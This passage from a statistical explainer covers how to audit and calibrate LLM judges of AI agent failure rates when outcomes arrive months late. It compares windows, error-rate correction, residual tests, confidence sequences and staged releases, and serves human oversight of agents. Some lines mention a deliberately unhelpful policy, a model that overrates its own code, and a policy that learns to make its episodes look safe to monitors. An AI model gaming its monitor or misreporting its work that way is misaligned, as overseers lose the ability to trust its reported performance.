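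| Months pooled | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 1.70 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

More audits reduce V but not dL, which is 0.6 points at a drift of 0.2 points a month. Quadrupling the audits would halve the standard error of a single month's estimate but reduce the total error only from 0.74 to 0.64.

The operator could instead fit a straight line to the monthly estimates and extend it to the present. With twelve months of audits, this removes the bias and leaves a standard error of 0.34 points, provided the trend is straight and continues. But a trend across old policies gives little reason to expect the next release to follow it.

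An alternative to a fixed window is exponential fading, which multiplies each month's weight by a factor α for every month that passes. Prati and de Faria analyse both for data streams. By their formula, fading with α = 0.6 has the same effective sample size as a window of four equally weighted months. The average age of the data is also the same, so under steady drift the two methods have exactly the same bias and variance. They differ after a sudden change. Four months after new outcomes begin to arrive, the window contains only new ones, while fading still gives 13% of the weight to old ones.

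The formula is too optimistic when the change is sudden, as it usually is with a release. If the failure rate jumped from 2% to 5.4% less than three months ago, every complete outcome predates the jump, so the estimate is 3.4 points too low whatever the value of k.

### Delay against the speed of change

Awad and Sengar describe the same problem using the ratio of the label delay to the time a change takes. They tested streams of 100,000 cases in which one rule for the correct label gradually replaced another over 10,000 cases. They call a ratio of 0.25 safe, because labels arrive before the new rule has taken over. At a ratio of 1, labels reflect a mixture of the two rules. They call a ratio of 2 unsafe, because the old rule is gone before its labels arrive; if the change is instantaneous, any delay is unsafe.

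On all six of their synthetic streams, accuracy at the moment of prediction fell as the ratio grew, except for a small gain at 0.25 for one method. Accuracy here is the geometric mean of the shares of rare and common cases that a model classified correctly. Predicting each case again shortly before its label arrived, with a model trained on everything received by then, raised accuracy by 0.10 to 0.14 at a ratio of 2, which recovered most of the loss. However, a revised score comes too late for a policy that has already trained on the old one.

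Real streams were less regular. A drift detector found 74 changes in a stream of insect recordings, yet delay barely affected accuracy. It found only 45 in a stream of forest data, where a delay of 1% of the stream's length reduced several methods' accuracy by more than half. The number of detected changes is therefore a poor guide to the damage from delay, which depends on how much each one changes the relationship between features and outcomes.

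The operator in the example is well outside the safe range. If each month's changes to the policy took effect gradually over 30 days, the ratio would be 90/30 = 3. For a ratio of 0.25, each change would have to be spread over about a year.

### Error rates measured on other agents

Some operators correct a yes-or-no judge with its error rates instead of fitting a calibration map. Let s₀ be the share of failures that the judge detected in an earlier labelled sample, and t₀ the share of successes that it correctly passed. If it now marks a share v of episodes as failures, the corrected failure rate is

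(v + t₀ − 1) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

Ameur and colleagues derive what happens when an operator reuses s₀ and t₀ for an agent on which the judge's true rates are s and t. If q is that agent's true failure rate, the estimate approaches q plus a bias of

[q (s − s₀) + (1 − q)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

The earlier alarm detects half of all failures and goes off for 1% of successes. If it detects only 30% of the new policy's failures, the estimate is 3.2% when the true failure rate is 5.4%. If it still detects half, but false alarms rise from 1% to 2%, the estimate is 7.3%. When failures are rare, a one-point change in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate nearly as much as a 20-point change in the detection rate.

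Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge doesn't reliably help. Ameur and colleagues show that voting makes the judge more accurate on episodes it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong, so the bias can grow.

Error rates carry over to a new policy if failures merely become more common and the judge treats each failure as before, whereas a calibration map carries over if episodes with a given score fail as often as before. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of positive cases in the calibration data while keeping it at 51% in the test data. With 30% or 70% positives, the map was off by 14 points in one direction or the other, while the error-rate method was off by less than 0.7 points. When the shares matched, the map was more precise. The operator can't know which condition holds without labels from the new policy.

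Ameur and colleagues also measured the bias from reusing error rates on the four-agent benchmark. They repeated the simulation 250 times and gave the error-rate method the exact rates for the calibration episodes, so all of its bias came from applying those rates to other agents.

| Method | Largest bias for any agent | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates from calibration episodes | 0.245 | 1.6% |
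| Corrected estimate, even random audits | Below 0.003 | 93.9% |
| Corrected estimate, audits allocated by uncertainty | Below 0.003 | 95.0% |

Reusing the error rates never produced the correct ranking of the four agents. Measuring separate rates for each kind of episode would fix this in principle, but it takes many labels. In another simulation, the researchers divided episodes into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's episodes belonged to kinds with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. The average error was 0.188 with 600 labels and still 0.077 with 4,800. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's own episodes reduced it to about 0.02.

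Public data suggest that the problem is real. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model judges on 1,302 expert-labelled attempts by four web agents at tasks such as shopping and updating schedules. For each judge, experts agreed with at most 70% of the attempts it marked as successful. An earlier analysis of three of these judges, cited by Ameur and colleagues, found that they recognised 84% to 88% of true successes in the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third, which included attempts cut off at the step limit. Applying error rates from the other agents to the one left out gave biases between −18.6 and +9.7 points.

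Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, which does not establish that length itself causes the misses. The three judges also ran on GPT-4o or its smaller version, so current judges may miss fewer successes. An operator whose new policy writes longer plans should still expect old error rates to be unreliable.

### Testing the calibration map on fresh audits

The operator can test whether an old calibration map still works by auditing a random sample of the new policy's episodes and checking whether their residuals average zero. Landesberg and Narayan propose this test for every new policy and also for new time periods, since a judge can drift even when the policy stays the same. The operator divides the weighted average residual by its standard error, and the map fails if the result is beyond about ±2. If the operator tests several policies at once, the limit has to be stricter.

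The test detected both the deliberately unhelpful policy described earlier and a model that overrated its own code on programming problems by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With few labels, the test can miss errors that matter. In the example, the old map gives the new policy an average score of 4%, so the average residual is 1.4 points. The table gives the approximate chance that the test detects this error.

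| Audits, drawn evenly | Standard error, in points | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 7% |
| 200 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 80% |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, which is far too few here. A map that passes with 200 audits could easily be wrong by three points. The operator should therefore report the confidence interval for the average residual along with the verdict. Even for a perfect map, narrowing that interval to plus or minus one point takes about 1,400 audits.

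Testing each group separately works better when the error is concentrated in one group. If routine episodes still failed 1% of the time, 450 routine audits would find 4.5 failures on average, and ten or more in less than 2% of months. At a true rate of 3%, they would find ten or more in 87% of months. Separate tests also detect errors that cancel in the overall average. If the flagged failure rate had fallen to 6.3% and the routine rate had risen to 3%, the overall residual would average zero although both groups' scores were wrong.

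If the map fails, the operator can use the corrected estimate for the average instead, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the map. Until it is refitted, they advise against reporting any absolute level for that policy.

The test also has to wait for the 90-day outcomes. The outcomes for version 4's June episodes are complete between 30 August and 28 September, when versions 6 and 7 are in service. If the map passes, the operator knows that it worked for version 4.

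### Looking at the results repeatedly

Operators will probably check the audits as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this repeated checking. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one per check, that all contain the true value with 95% probability.

Ameur and colleagues construct one from a betting game. To test a candidate failure rate θ, a gambler starts with one unit of money. Each episode multiplies the money by 1 + λW, where λ is a small fixed stake and W is the episode's contribution to the corrected estimate minus θ. If θ is the true rate, W averages zero and the game is fair. The chance that the gambler ever has 20 units is then at most 5%. At each look, the interval contains every θ against which the gambler has less than 20 units. (The full method averages the results of several stakes and bets in both directions.)

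They simulated 200 streams of 3,000 episodes and checked the intervals after every episode. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams, while the confidence sequences did so in 99.5%. At the end, the confidence sequences were wider on average than the ordinary intervals. They narrow more slowly when audits are rare, because the stake must be smaller than the lowest audit probability to keep the gambler out of debt, which means below 0.5% in the example.

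The guarantee holds only if the expected outcome stays the same from one episode to the next. That is true for one frozen agent on independently drawn tasks, but not for an agent that receives updates, so the operator has to start a new sequence for each version of the policy. Each episode should also enter the sequence only on its 90th day, because otherwise failures would enter before successes and bias the estimate upward.

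*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average loss over a recent window of cases, so it doesn't need a stable target. The method uses a labelled random sample from the window to calculate an upper bound that stays valid when checked repeatedly. While the bound is below a safety limit, the system keeps running with adjustments that take few resources, such as recalibration. Once the bound exceeds the limit, the system hands cases to people, and the operator may return to an earlier version or retrain. This is a sensible way to connect audits to decisions, but it assumes that labels arrive soon after they are requested. If outcomes take 90 days, the bound would describe a window from three months ago.

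### Responses before the outcomes arrive

**Checking inputs without labels.** An operator can immediately compare this month's features and scores with last month's. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such checks on 590,540 online card transactions, with artificial changes added to later months. A combination of three checks, on the scores, the features and the model's confidence, detected every change that affected the features but none that affected only the outcomes. No check without labels could detect such an outcome change if the features and scores looked the same.

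In the example, these checks would reveal the rise in flagged episodes from 10% to 30% within a day, but they would miss the tripling of routine failures. They take little effort and are worth running, and an alarm is a good reason to audit more. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the calibration still holds, especially if the policy has learned to make its episodes look safe.

**Using failures that surface early.** The group test on 450 routine audits can detect a problem before the 90 days are over. If failures surface at the usual speed, the chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% is about 45% after 30 days, 79% after 60, and 87% after the full 90. This is probably the most useful early warning, but it would miss a new policy whose failures take longer to surface.

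The operator can keep a frozen comparison policy by continuing to send a random 5% of tasks to version 1. If the failure rate rises for both versions, the cause is a change in the tasks or the world, but if it rises only for the newer one, the cause is the policy. The frozen policy's failure rate is also more stable, so audits from different months can be combined into one estimate as long as the tasks stay similar. With 200 audits a month, six months would give a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. However, some users would get an outdated version, and the operator would still need to audit the new policy.

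**Releasing more slowly.** An operator who keeps a policy in service for 180 days has complete outcomes from it during the second half of that time, but one who replaces the policy every month never has any for the current policy. A staged release has smaller drawbacks than a general delay. If the new policy gets 10% of tasks at first, its 10,000 episodes a month still allow 1,000 audits, and these are about as precise as they would be after a full release. If the policy fails 5.4% of the time, it causes 340 extra failures a month instead of 3,400. An operator can slow down this way between releases, but not between the updates of a training run.

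**Reporting bounds instead of a single estimate.** Suppose 5% of the new policy's episodes are of a kind no old audit covers, and the other 95% fail 4% of the time. The covered episodes contribute 3.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the uncovered ones could contribute anything from 0 to 5, so the overall rate is between 3.8% and 8.8%. Ameur and colleagues derive bounds of this form. In their example, the bounds were 0.445 and 0.645 and the true value was 0.525, while extrapolating from short episodes gave 0.431.

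Bounds also limit what an operator can conclude about rankings, because one policy is definitely better than another only if their ranges don't overlap. Ameur and colleagues tested this rule in 1,000 simulations in which the true values lay away from the middle of their ranges. Rankings based on the midpoints were never exactly right, but the rule always gave sets of possible ranks that included the true ones.

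For concept shift, the operator has to choose a range for the failure rate. If the routine failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the new policy's overall failure rate is between 4.0% and 5.4%, but the operator can't confirm from the old audits that 3% is high enough. Once the outcomes of earlier releases are complete, the largest change in the routine rate between those releases is a reasonable starting point for setting the range, although training against the predictor could cause a larger change.
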